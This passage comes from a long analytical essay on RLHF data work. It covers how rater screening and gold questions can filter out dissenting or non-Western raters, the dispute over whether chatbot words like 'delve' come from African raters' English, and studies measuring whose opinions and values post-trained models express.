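After: 0.394 × 0.30 + 0.606 × 0.80 = 0.603

Finally, the requester shows the pair to three randomly chosen raters and keeps the majority's choice. The majority prefers A about 65 percent of the time, which is the combined probability that all three raters prefer it (0.603³ = 0.219) or exactly two do (3 × 0.603² × 0.397 = 0.433).

The original 100 raters were evenly divided and nobody has changed their mind, but the data show almost a two-to-one preference for A. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between the two scores grows from 0 to about 0.6.

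Most of this shift comes from the test. Without it, the vote would have left support for A at 50 percent, because voting only enlarges an existing lead. That lead can also belong to the answer favoured by the local norm. If 80 percent of the raters who passed followed the local norm, 40 percent of all raters would prefer A, and a majority vote among three raters would lower support for A to 35 percent.

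The example simplifies by dividing raters into two groups, although the experiments across countries found that people from the same country differ a great deal. It also assumes that local-norm raters who pass the test keep giving their own views. If they passed by guessing what the requester wanted, as Gonzalo had to, and keep guessing, their own views are missing from the ratings and support for A rises further.

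### Evidence from real filters

Published agreement rates suggest that many careful people would get gold questions about which answer is better wrong. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that raters agreed with OpenAI's researchers on 77 percent of one set of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with each other on only 73 percent. The researchers' agreement fell to about 65 percent on the hardest comparisons, but reached about 95 percent when they discussed the cases. OpenAI had reported a year earlier, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), that its comparisons had no unambiguous right answer and that low agreement made quality control harder for Scale AI.

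OpenAI nevertheless used agreement with its researchers to choose InstructGPT's raters. Ouyang and colleagues looked for candidates who agreed with the researchers at least 75 percent of the time, both in flagging sensitive text and in ranking answers, though they didn't apply the cutoff strictly. The average researcher's agreement rate on the earlier project was 73 percent, just below this cutoff, although the tasks were different.

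This screening apparently didn't produce a more uniform team. The screened raters agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time, while a second group from the same vendors, who hadn't taken the test, agreed 77.3 percent of the time. Both groups strongly preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's. One possible reason for the screened raters' lower agreement is that OpenAI wanted a team that covered many topics and cultural groups, so it also asked candidates which ones they could judge sensitive speech about. These results are evidence that an entry test doesn't always narrow the range of views.

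Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite a lower agreement rate of 63 percent for Anthropic, which chose its raters mainly for their writing. This fits the idea that raters agree more when they are selected for agreement, but the companies also gave their raters different answers to compare, which could explain some of the difference.

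When OpenAI took the majority choice of three raters on its summaries, agreement with its researchers rose from 72 to 77 percent. But it usually collected only one rating per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons. Its attempts to filter the data generally made the reward model less accurate, and leaving out the raters who agreed least with others brought no improvement. A requester may therefore gain little by removing dissenters, even if it cares only about how well the reward model works.

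Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, directly tested whether common filters remove the right people. They needed data in which someone had already identified the spammers, and only two of the 22 datasets they considered were suitable. One was the all-American part of DICES, the collection of provocative chatbot conversations, where 19 of 123 raters were spammers. The other was a survey of 207 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for online piecework, including 40 spammers. The researchers scored everyone by three methods, including CrowdTruth and average agreement with other raters, and removed the lowest scorers first.

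The filters often removed people who disagreed and left spammers in. They worked best when they removed fewer than 5 percent of raters. Beyond that, every method moved the average rating further from that of the genuine raters. The filters flag erratic answers, but most spammers were indistinguishable from everyone else, and those who did stand out tended to repeat the same answer, varying less than genuine raters did.

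Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that two datasets are a narrow basis for their findings, and that they relied on other people's judgement of who counted as a spammer. They also didn't compare countries, so their results don't show that raters in the Global South are more likely to be removed.

In a simulation, researchers know the minority's true opinions and can check whether they survive. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, created 150 artificial raters, 80 percent in a majority group and 20 percent in a minority, and gave each of 500 items five ratings. As they increased the share of items on which the groups disagreed, majority voting and four standard statistical methods kept recovering the majority's opinion but increasingly missed the minority's. This is because, when five careful raters are drawn at random from such a pool, the minority's answer wins a divisive item only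 about 6 percent of the time.

In *The Consensus Trap*, a 2026 review of research on data labelling, Munir and colleagues criticise what they call the "noisy sensor" fallacy, which treats raters as faulty instruments and their differences as errors to be corrected statistically. They also point out that a project can raise its agreement score by removing raters who disagree, and then present the score as proof of quality. In one study they cite, changing the make-up of a simulated jury of raters altered 14 percent of decisions about toxicity.

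Munir and colleagues say that consensus typically defaults to a Western, white, male perspective. This may be true of many research datasets, but it depends on who the raters are. In an office full of Filipinos, an American view can win only if the guideline or the earlier checks have favoured it. The review sorts papers by theme and doesn't measure effects, and most of the studies it covers concern richer countries. It is good evidence that researchers often treat disagreement as error, but it doesn't show how many dissenting answers commercial vendors discard.

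### Where the checks fail to enforce the guideline

Gold questions cover only cases that the requester has already decided. Suppose a user wants help with a wedding speech and the guideline doesn't mention how to address older relatives. A rater who has passed every test must still rely on her own sense of respect. If she is the only person to rate that comparison, as was usual for InstructGPT, her answer can't be compared with a colleague's or outvoted. Even in the summary project, 80 to 90 percent of each rater's questions came from outside the shared pool. In the worked example, the local-norm raters still supply 39 percent of the answers after the test.

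Hasty raters can also pass quality checks, particularly if they are consistent. Fleisig and colleagues simulated spammers who always gave the most common answer, and found that the agreement-based filters couldn't catch them. If most chatbot replies in a batch are harmless, a rater who marks everything "safe" will agree with her colleagues most of the time, even though her answers reflect the guideline or her own culture only by chance. A thoughtful rater who objects to some of the replies may get a lower score.

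Some raters may hand the task to a chatbot. Most of the evidence comes from surveys and small writing tasks, not commercial rating. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave 250 Americans a survey about drones and recorded their typing, copying and pasting. They suspected chatbot use in under 10 percent of responses on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research and labelling, but in over 80 percent on Mechanical Turk. They could not confirm individual cases. They also cite an earlier estimate that 33 to 46 percent of Mechanical Turk workers used a chatbot to summarise text, a task closer to a rater's job. According to *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 34 percent of Prolific participants in another study said they used chatbots for questions requiring a written answer.

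These figures don't measure how common the habit is among raters in Kenya or the Philippines. Xu and Malkin mention interviews in which participants said they used chatbots to polish their answers rather than create them, and a rater who has to justify her ratings in a second language has more reason to do that. But if she gives the chatbot the guideline and both answers and copies its verdict, the requester gets a model's interpretation of the rule submitted as hers.

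A rater who uses a chatbot may do better on the usual quality checks. Chatbots pass attention checks, arguably more reliably than people do, and they can easily write the specific explanations that a reviewer wants to see. Asking people not to use AI worked on Prolific, where Xu and Malkin then found no suspected cases. On Mechanical Turk they disabled copying and pasting instead, which reduced chatbot use but made the data worse.

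### The case for filtering

Without any filter, much of the data would be careless. Spammers made up 15 percent of the raters in the DICES data and 19 percent in the Mechanical Turk survey, and answers from people who click without reading don't represent any culture's views. Careless answers can also obscure a minority's opinions, because a smaller group has fewer good answers to outweigh the bad ones. In the simulation by Ivey and colleagues, raising the rate of careless answers from zero to 25 percent made even their own method for preserving minority opinions about 4 percent less accurate for the minority.

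The test in the worked example would be very effective against carelessness. If each gold question has two possible answers, someone who clicks at random has only about a 5 percent chance of passing. The requester could replace the four cultural questions with neutral ones without changing that chance, and 99 percent of the local-norm raters would then pass instead of 43 percent. Fleisig and colleagues similarly recommend test questions with unambiguous answers, along with information such as how long a rater spends on each task.

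A requester with a prescriptive guideline has a reason to keep the cultural questions in the test, because it wants to exclude even careful raters if they don't apply its rule on rudeness. Under a descriptive guideline, the same test would remove opinions the requester is paying to collect.

Statistical methods might preserve some of those opinions. Ivey and colleagues propose one that estimates a separate correct answer for each group of raters and counts only departures from a rater's own group as carelessness. In their simulation, its estimates of each rater's reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a widely used method that assumes one correct answer for everyone. But the requester has to know each rater's group, and the members of each group have to mostly agree. If the requester grouped raters by country, the method would count a Kenyan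 who disagreed with most other Kenyans as careless.

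## Whether chatbots write like the people who rated them

Quality checks can enforce only what a guideline covers, and guidelines seldom cover word choice. A requester may ask for a friendly tone or forbid lecturing, but a gold question is unlikely to depend on whether an answer "explores" a subject or "delves into" it. A rater who thinks one wording sounds more educated can keep choosing it without lowering their accuracy score. Style is therefore one of the most likely ways for raters' own habits to influence a chatbot. Since 2024, people have argued about whether ChatGPT's English is partly African.

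### The dispute over "delve"

On 7 April 2024 Paul Graham, an American investor and essayist, posted on Twitter that someone had sent him an unsolicited proposal containing the word "delve", which he took as a sign that ChatGPT had written it. The post drew more than 17 million views and many angry replies, especially from Nigerians, who pointed out that they had learned such words at school and used them in formal writing long before chatbots existed. Nine days later Alex Hern suggested in the Guardian that the two observations were connected, because "delve" is much more common in Nigerian business English than in England or the United States, and African workers had helped to train the models. He described the result as "an AI system that writes slightly like an African".

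Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, recounts this dispute and checks Hern's claim against a large collection of online news. "Delve into" was most frequent in places like Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, and neither Nigeria nor Ghana was near the top. This weakens the idea that the phrase is distinctively African, but it doesn't quite refute Hern, who compared Nigeria with England and the United States, not with Malaysia. Chatbots could also have picked up the phrase from Indian raters, since many raters are Indian.

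Other counts are too small to settle the matter. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) identified 21 word forms that ChatGPT overused and that had spiked in biomedical abstracts since 2020 for no obvious reason. "Delves", for example, rose from 0.2 to 14.4 occurrences per million words. They looked for the 21 words in the International Corpus of English, which has samples from many countries, and found that they were not especially common in any national variety. But most of these samples contain only about a million words, so a word as rare as "delves" might not appear in them.

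Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, found "delve" about four times as often in Nigerian texts as in American ones, which agrees with Hern. The Nigerian figure is based on five pairs of neighbouring words that include some form of "delve". Each word usually forms one pair with the word before it and another with the word after it, so the Nigerian writers may have used "delve" only three times in 400,000 words.

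Even if Nigerians do use the word more, that doesn't show how ChatGPT picked it up. Marcus Olang, a Kenyan writer, proposed a different history in a 2025 essay on the Substack blog marcusolang. A client had told Olang that one of his proposals sounded like ChatGPT and sent it back for "a more human touch". Olang accepts that Kenyan writing resembles ChatGPT's, and traces the Kenyan style to the English composition paper in the national primary school exam. Pupils had 40 minutes to write an essay that could decide which secondary school they went to. Teachers drilled them in lists of "wow words" and taught them to write that someone strode purposefully rather than walked. A good essay opened with a proverb, joined its paragraphs with linking phrases and returned to the proverb at the end.

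This style came from the English of colonial administrators, missionaries and headmasters, and it remained a mark of education after independence. Language models learn from huge amounts of formal writing, including books, legal documents and academic papers, and Olang argues that they came to associate the same kind of prose with authority. On this account, Kenyans and ChatGPT write alike because they learned from similar texts, and would do so even if no Kenyan had ever rated a chatbot's answer.

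Olang's essay is only testimony about a school system, but it gives a good reason not to treat resemblance as proof of influence. Still, formal training text alone probably can't explain the chatbot's vocabulary. "Delves" appeared 183 times per million words in the abstracts that Juzek and Ward had ChatGPT write, compared with about three times per million at most in the research papers, news and Wikipedia pages they examined. These collections are only a stand-in for OpenAI's training text, which the company doesn't disclose, but they cover much of the formal writing Olang has in mind.

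Juzek and Ward then tested whether post-training was the cause. They measured how well two forms of Meta's Llama 2, one with post-training and one without, predicted human abstracts and ChatGPT's rewritten versions. The form without post-training predicted both almost equally well, but the post-trained form predicted ChatGPT's versions clearly better, scoring 0.89 on them and 1.05 on the human abstracts, where lower means better prediction. So post-training seems to move models towards this style, although the test can't show which part of post-training does it, or whether the 21 words account for the difference.

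### What raters in the Global South prefer

If raters caused the overuse, people like them should prefer texts that contain the overused words. Juzek and Ward first tested this on 201 people in India, who chose between pairs of scientific abstracts, one with several of the 21 words and one with none. The participants showed no significant preference overall, but when "delve" appeared in the first sentence, they preferred the other abstract. Juzek and Ward suspect that many participants associated the word with AI by the time of the study. They also think their method made some abstracts worse, because they had made ChatGPT include words such as "surpasses" whether or not they fit the research.

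Juzek and Ward (2025) designed a better test for their next study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They first identified which words post-training had made more common in a newer model, Llama 3.2. They gave the versions with and without post-training the first halves of 9,853 biomedical abstracts and had them write the rest. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words without post-training and 51.4 times with it. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. Some results were accidents, such as a large rise in "radar", which was the subject of several abstracts.

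For the experiment, they had the post-trained model write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. They discarded any version that contained one of the 21 best-known AI words, including "delve", because participants might recognise them. They scored the remaining versions by how many of the favoured words each contained, giving more weight to words whose use post-training had increased most. Finally, they chose 30 pairs, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring version of the same abstract at about the same length.

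Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people through Prolific, all from Global South countries that use English officially or in everyday life. The countries included Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines. Ninety percent of the participants were from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia. The researchers asked each person to judge 20 of the pairs and paid an average of $15 an hour.

Nearly half the recruits were excluded from the analysis. Eleven completed too few items, 158 failed the attention checks and 18 repeatedly answered faster than anyone could read. The remaining 213 people gave 4,039 ratings and chose the version with more of the favoured words 52.4 percent of the time.

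Juzek and Ward report that this result is highly significant, but their main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, even though each person judged about 19 pairs and there were only 30 pairs in total. They also ran a regression that allows for differences between people and between pairs, which gives the same 52.4 percent with a standard error of about 1.6 points. They report very high significance for this too, but that comes from comparing 52.4 percent with zero. It should be compared with 50 percent, and it is only one and a half standard errors above that, a difference that could easily be chance.

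Preferences also varied between pairs. When the high-scoring version contained "nuanced", participants chose it only 46.6 percent of the time, compared with 54.5 percent for the other pairs. The averages imply that about eight of the 30 pairs contained the word. Perhaps participants had learned to distrust "nuanced" as they had "delve". But "nuanced" was also the word that post-training had increased most, so a preference for it would have been the strongest support for the theory.

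Juzek and Ward had no comparison group from the Global North, which is the most serious gap in their evidence on whose English chatbots write. Americans or Britons might have chosen the same versions 52 or 56 percent of the time. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people like these raters prefer the words post-training favours, and no evidence that they prefer them more than anyone else does. Juzek and Ward leave open whether geography, dialect, age or the task itself explains the preference. They still conclude that workers from the Global South are now influencing the language of technologies used worldwide, which is more than their experiment can support.

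### How a slight preference can grow

A preference of 52.4 to 47.6 would be hard to notice in any one rater's work, but it may still matter because post-training can turn a small difference in score into a large difference in behaviour. Training rewards the chatbot for high scores and penalises it for moving away from its starting version. The penalty for each answer is a number b multiplied by the logarithm of how many times more likely the answer has become, so the chatbot can change a lot when b is small.

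At the best possible balance, the chatbot can't gain by making answer A slightly more likely and answer B slightly less likely. The score minus the penalty must therefore be the same for both answers, and rearranging that condition gives:

new odds of A over B = original odds × e^((score of A − score of B) / b)

In the Bradley-Terry formula, a 52.4 percent preference corresponds to a score difference of log(0.524 / 0.476), or about 0.096. If b is 0.05, the odds rise by a factor of e^1.92, or about 6.8. A chatbot that originally wrote the two versions equally often would then write the preferred one 87 percent of the time. The result depends heavily on b:

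| b | Odds multiplied by | Share of preferred version, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 52% |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 62% |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 72% |
| 0.05 | 6.8 | 87% |
| 0.02 | 122 | 99% |

When b is 1, the chatbot reproduces the raters' division, and any smaller value exaggerates it. The same arithmetic applies to a slight preference among raters in Boston, so it can explain how a habit grows but not where it came from. Something similar seems to happen with formatting. Juzek and Ward cite research in which subtle preferences for features such as bold type and emojis led to substantial differences in how models behaved.

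Real training only approximates the formula. The formula assumes that the reward model has learned the preference exactly, but careless ratings can easily hide a difference this small. It also assumes that training continues until no improvement is possible, whereas developers usually stop earlier. It compares whole texts rather than individual words, and Juzek and Ward selected pairs from the extremes of what the model wrote, so the factor of 6.8 isn't a forecast of how much more often a chatbot will use any particular word.

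The exponential also magnifies measurement errors. Given the standard error in the regression, the true preference could plausibly lie between about 49 and 55.5 percent. With b at 0.05, the lower figure would make the wordier version a little less common, while the upper one would multiply its odds by about 80. For the pairs containing "nuanced", the 46.6 percent preference implies that the odds should fall to about a fifteenth of what they were. Llama's post-training instead made "nuanced" more than 80 times as common. Meta's raters may have liked the word before it became notorious, but these participants' choices can't explain why Llama uses it.

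### Llama before and after Remotasks left Nigeria

Chooi instead looked for traces of Nigerian English in the models themselves. Scale AI withdrew Remotasks from Nigeria in March 2024, between Meta's releases of Llama 2 in July 2023 and Llama 3.1 in July 2024. If Nigerians had rated answers for Llama 2 but not for Llama 3.1, only Llama 2 should have moved towards Nigerian English. Chooi skipped Llama 3, which came out six weeks after the withdrawal and might still have been trained on Nigerian ratings.

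Chooi had both models, with and without post-training, answer the same two sets of standard test prompts. The answers were then compared with 400,000 words of written Nigerian English and about seven million words of American English. The comparison uses pairs of neighbouring words, such as "it is" or "such as". If p is a pair's share of one text, q its share of the other and m the average of the two, the distance between the texts is:

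√(½ Σ p log₂(p / m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q / m))

The sums include all pairs of words. A pair equally common in both texts adds nothing, while a pair found in only one adds half its share. The distance is therefore 0 for texts with identical shares and 1 for texts with no pairs in common.

Chooi then subtracted each model's distance from Nigerian English from its distance from American English, so a larger gap means the model is relatively closer to Nigerian English. Next, Chooi calculated how much this gap changed during post-training. Comparing that change in the two models should cancel out anything already present before post-training.

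| Model | Distance from Nigerian texts | Distance from American texts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 before post-training | 0.6913 | 0.7062 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2 after post-training | 0.6946 | 0.7128 | 0.0182 |
| Llama 3.1 before post-training | 0.6915 | 0.7064 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1 after post-training | 0.7091 | 0.7224 | 0.0133 |

The gap grew by 0.0033 for Llama 2 and shrank by 0.0016 for Llama 3.1. These are the directions Chooi expected, but the changes are tiny on a scale from 0 to 1, and the published distances have no margins of error. Post-training moved both models further from both the Nigerian and the American texts, though it moved Llama 2 less far from the Nigerian ones.

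The first and third rows are more worrying because they show that both models were closer to the Nigerian texts before any rater had influenced them, even though they had learned from internet text that Chooi describes as mostly American. The measure must therefore reflect something besides nationality, most likely the kinds of writing in each collection. Chooi acknowledges this problem but couldn't find Nigerian and American collections of the same kind.

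Chooi looked for word pairs that were more common in the Nigerian texts and had increased more in Llama 2 than in Llama 3.1. The list included "it is" and "is not", while the corresponding American list had "it's a" and "it's not". Chooi connects the uncontracted forms with the status of formal English in Nigeria, where most people learn the language at school and avoiding contractions can show that a writer is educated. This would fit Olang's account of Kenya. But a survey that Chooi cites found that 87 percent of students at one Nigerian institution used contractions in their writing, and people around their age probably do much of the rating.

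The rest of the two lists looks more like a contrast between kinds of writing than between countries. The American list also has "i was", "and then" and "trying to", which are common in stories and personal writing, probably including Nigerian novels. The Nigerian list has "should be", "such as" and "by the", which are probably common in American textbooks.

Chooi argues that if post-training simply made models more formal, Llama 3.1 would have avoided contractions too. But Meta may have asked for a more relaxed tone in the later model. Business Insider reported that by 2025 Meta was paying freelancers to make its chatbots less preachy, and Meta may have started earlier. The models also differ in size, since the version of Llama 2 that Chooi tested has 13 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 has eight billion. Meta may also have changed its example answers between the two releases.

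The central assumption, that Nigerians rated answers for Llama 2, is an inference. Chooi considers it highly likely that Meta used Scale AI, partly because Meta bought 49 percent of the company in 2025. Even if Meta did, Scale AI could have given the work to people in other countries, as it later did for nearly all the English ratings in HelpSteer3.

"Delve" itself doesn't fit the theory well. Llama 3.1, supposedly trained without the Nigerians, used it more often than Llama 2, with 12 word pairs in 244,000 compared with seven in 224,000. Post-training did increase its use more in Llama 2, about eightfold compared with sixfold in Llama 3.1, which might reflect the Nigerians' influence. Chooi rightly draws no conclusion from such small numbers.

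Chooi suggests a sharper test. Remotasks left Kenya as well as Nigeria but stayed in the Philippines, so if raters' English shapes the models, later models should have moved away from Kenyan English but not from Philippine English. New Zealand English could serve as a control, since few raters are likely to live there.

### The American default

Chatbots mostly write American English, though raters from former British colonies might be expected to pass on British spelling. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) compares models' output using 1,813 matched pairs of American and British forms. Unless told which English to use, the models mainly used American forms. When asked for British English, they used more British forms, but American ones sometimes remained.

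Scholars of the varieties of English around the world reached a similar view in *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing* (2026). One remarked that chatbots leave standard American English as the only dominant variety in formal writing. When another asked ChatGPT for a Nigerian version of an academic abstract, it exaggerated features associated with Nigerian speech online until the text was no longer academic. An educated Nigerian rater would be unlikely to write like that or to reward it. If such raters have influenced ChatGPT's ordinary style, the model still doesn't associate that style with Nigerian English.

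This evidence counts against the idea that chatbots have absorbed a whole African variety of English, but less strongly against a subtler influence. If both answers contain "color", a rater who writes "colour" can't choose her own spelling. But one answer may well be more formal than the other, or use more learned vocabulary, and then her preference can affect the model. Raters could therefore make a model more formal without changing its American spelling.

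Raters may also suppress their own English voluntarily. Ugwuanyi argues that they learn to treat the requester's standard as good language, even when it makes their own variety look incorrect. Miceli and Posada found something similar among Latin American workers, who tried to protect their accounts by guessing what the client wanted. A Kenyan rater who has learned that clients expect American English may mark down a normal Kenyan phrase. Her background then affects her ratings mainly through her idea of what an American would like.

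### Haste, age and a taste for formal prose

Time pressure could lead raters in any country to the same preferences. Juzek and Ward suggest that rushed raters judge an answer partly by words that sound sophisticated, because spotting these is quicker than checking the content. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* also lists time pressure as a reason for relying on superficial features, but does not measure the effect. If time pressure is the cause, raters paid by the task in Texas and Nigeria would favour the same words, and giving both groups more time would change the chatbot's style more than replacing either group.

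The 2025 experiment is a poor test of haste. Its participants earned far more than most African raters, and Juzek and Ward excluded the people who answered fastest. That was sensible quality control, but it removed the participants who most resembled hurried workers. Juzek and Ward could have learned more about haste by giving some people a time limit and letting others read at their own pace.

Age is another possible explanation. Almost all of the 21 words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT was released, and raters tend to be young. Whichever country the raters lived in, the chatbot may have picked up young people's vocabulary slightly before everyone else did. The participants in the 2025 experiment averaged 30 years old, but Juzek and Ward didn't compare younger and older ones.

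People may also like text simply because it feels familiar and well organised. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites research that attributes part of the sameness of chatbot writing to "typicality bias", human raters' tendency to favour familiar text. This bias could explain smooth sentences and predictable structure better than it explains "delve", which was rare in scientific abstracts before ChatGPT. Olang's teachers rewarded both smooth, predictable writing and the impressive words on their lists.

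The best evidence for a cause wider than any one variety of English comes from other languages. For *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) gave an OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences in each language and compared its endings with the ones journalists had written. In English, the model used "emphasize" in 5,180 endings, while the journalists used it in 16. Verbs with similar meanings were among the most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages, including Finnish, Turkish and Chinese. Nouns meaning "importance" or something similar were overused in 20, and adjectives such as "innovative" in 18.

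A habit peculiar to Nigerian business English would not easily explain why chatbots often use a particular Finnish verb. Across languages, chatbots repeat certain ideas, particularly that something is important and deserves emphasis, more than they repeat words from one dialect. That fits a general preference for prose that sounds serious and helpful.

The agreement across languages doesn't rule out the raters' influence, however. Juzek points out that a multilingual model represents different languages in a shared way, so a preference learned mainly from English ratings could spread to words with similar meanings in other languages. The agreement could also come from the large amount of English in the original training text. The overused words also differ between companies' models. The ranking of overused English words for OpenAI's model correlated at 0.85 with the ranking for Anthropic's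 Haiku but at only 0.46 with the one for Google's Gemini. Different raters, training text or instructions might explain this.

Korean initially looked like an exception, because the model's characteristic words had become less common in Korean news by 2024. Lee (2026), in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, found that the change in academic writing had only just begun by then. By 2026, a formal verb meaning "suggest" or "imply" appeared in 21.4 percent of abstracts, four times the share expected from earlier trends. The characteristic words also changed between 2025 and 2026, apparently in step with new generations of models. Lee found that translation of chatbot English into Korean didn't explain the shift.

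The English words that chatbots favour also change quickly. In Juzek and Ward's tests, "delves" fell from 183 occurrences per million words in GPT-3.5's abstracts to 23 in GPT-4o-mini's, while "underscores" rose from 60 to 1,049. National varieties of English don't change that fast. Companies can replace their raters, but they can also discourage an embarrassing word, and raters who have read jokes about "delve" may start rejecting it.

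The habit may not come mainly from preference comparisons. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models to name things such as a tree or a tool in one word. "Oak" made up 95 percent of the answers for trees, and Chinese companies' models gave answers about as conventional as those from the big American companies' models. Parikh also examined three openly published training processes stage by stage. The models moved most towards the shared answers when they learned from example answers, and the later stages changed little.

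These results may not carry over to style, because naming a tree is very different from writing an essay. If they do, the English of the people who wrote the examples matters most. But models now write most of the examples, as Lambert reports, so a new chatbot may get much of its style from an older one. Any influence the original writers had could then persist after they lost the work, and nobody could trace it to them by looking up where the current raters live.

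Separating these causes would require an experiment that Chooi proposes, which would train identical models on the same example answers and then train each on ratings from a different English-speaking country. That would be expensive. A much cheaper first step would be to show Juzek and Ward's 30 publicly available pairs of abstracts to a few hundred Americans.

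## Whose opinions trained models express

Raters could pass on their values to a model as well as their vocabulary. If they do, a chatbot rated in Nairobi or Manila should lean towards Kenyan or Filipino opinion on subjects such as religion, marriage and immigration. Influence on opinions is easier to check than influence on style, because pollsters have already asked people in dozens of countries the same questions about these subjects.

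### Giving a chatbot an opinion poll

Researchers usually give a model multiple-choice questions from an international survey. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so they can look up how likely it is to answer A, B or C. They treat these probabilities like poll percentages and measure how much these differ from each country's answers. A common measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the square of the distance that Chooi used to compare texts. Subtracting it from 1 gives a similarity score, which is 1 when the answers match exactly.

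Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 80 percent, while 70 percent of Americans and 40 percent of Nigerians say yes. Its similarity score is about 0.99 for the United States and 0.88 for Nigeria, a gap of about 0.11. Even a large difference in opinion produces a fairly small gap, and the gap is often smaller when averaged over many questions.

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) used this method in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* to study the effects of post-training. They chose 245 questions that people in the United States, China, Jordan, Brazil, Nigeria, Germany and Australia had all answered, and put them to nine small open models at different stages of training.

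Before post-training, Llama 2's answers were 2.5 points closer to Nigerian opinion than to American opinion, but afterwards they were 3.5 points closer to American opinion. They were already closer to American opinion than to Jordanian or Chinese opinion, and the difference grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points for Jordan and from 1.4 to 3.1 for China. The other models showed similar trends, and all of them went from being closer to Nigerian opinion to being closer to American opinion. The differences between the United States and Brazil, Germany and Australia changed little.

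Chooi thinks Nigerians rated Llama 2. If they did, its opinions moved away from its raters' opinions, even though its word choice may have moved slightly towards Nigerian English. But of the four finished chatbots in the study, only Llama 2 had learned from people's comparisons. The developers of the other three, Tülu 2, Starling and Zephyr, used ratings from OpenAI's GPT-4, and those models moved the same way. The shift can therefore happen without any human comparing answers, although GPT-4 had itself learned from human ratings and may have passed on a bias.

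Another possible explanation is that post-training exposed a lean the model already had. Before post-training, a model is often bad at multiple-choice questions and may spread its probabilities almost evenly across the answers, which would bring it closer to whichever country is most divided. The similarity scores fit both explanations.

### What else post-training changed

Ryan and colleagues also tested how well the models understood different kinds of English. They used transcripts of a game in which one player describes a secret word without using certain obvious clues and the other guesses it. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English. Each model read the conversations up to the correct guess and had to supply the word.

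Before post-training, the models answered correctly only 5 to 8 percent of the time, whether the speakers were American, Nigerian or Indian. After learning from example answers, one version of Mistral improved by 29.3 percentage points on American conversations, 20.3 on Nigerian ones and 15.2 on Indian ones. Preference training changed the scores much less. Post-training can therefore make a chatbot more useful to Nigerians and Indians but improve it even more for Americans.

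Models did better in other languages than one might expect from training aimed at English speakers. Their reading comprehension improved significantly in most of the nine languages tested, which included Swahili, and got significantly worse in none. Results were mixed on a second task, finding the answer to a question in a passage, and every model got worse at it in Bengali. Ryan and colleagues traced Tülu's gains to its example answers. Its developers had meant to use English, but 13 percent of the examples were in other languages, including only 71 in Bengali.

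Ryan and colleagues collected 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had the reward model behind Starling score answers naming each of 181 countries. On average it rated the United States above 99.4 percent of the other countries. Its ranking of about 20 countries also closely matched how favourably Americans had viewed them in a 2017 Gallup poll, with a correlation of 0.93. But the finished chatbot didn't share this ranking, and ranked countries much as other models built on Mistral did.

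The likely reason is that a reward model affects a chatbot only by scoring the answers it writes during training. If no training prompt asks about countries, the reward model never scores answers about them. This was one reward model, trained on GPT-4's ratings, but the same would apply to one trained on human ratings. Suppose Filipino raters have firm views on divorce and the requester's prompts are all about emails and recipes. The reward model may pick up some of those views, but it would not pass them on to the chatbot because it would never score an answer about divorce.

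### Newer models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly still find a Western lean, though it is hard to measure precisely. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated a widely cited study by Tao and colleagues, which had placed five GPT models near English-speaking and Protestant European countries on a map of the world's values. The map draws on ten survey questions on topics such as abortion, trust in other people and the importance of God. One axis runs from concern with survival to self-expression, and the other from traditional to secular values.

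Nguyen and Ahmad tested 12 models of American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese origin. They couldn't place two of them, which refused to answer some of the questions. The other ten were all in the self-expressive half of the map.

The exact positions were much less stable. Changing only the tone of the instructions moved one model by 2.4 units, which is as large as the distance between some countries. In 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, random variation and changes of wording together outweighed the differences between models. Such maps therefore don't reliably show that one company's chatbot is closer to Sweden than another's. The criticism is weaker against the models' shared Western lean, because Nguyen and Ahmad compared the noise with the differences between models. If every model gave the same Western answer, those differences would be close to zero and even a little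 noise would exceed them.

People seldom ask chatbots survey questions, so Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, tested their advice. The study gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which all now have successors, ten personal dilemmas on subjects such as arranged marriage, an eldest child moving abroad and disagreeing with a manager. The prompts were written as if from users in ten countries, in English or the local language. Two other models scored how individualist each piece of advice was, from 1 to 5, and Jeripity Venkata subtracted from that a score for local opinion based on the World Values Survey.

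On average, the chatbots' advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local opinion. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria and 0.82 for India, but for Japan the advice was more group-minded than survey answers there would suggest. Advice about women's careers after marriage was far more individualist than local opinion, while advice about challenging a manager was slightly too deferential.

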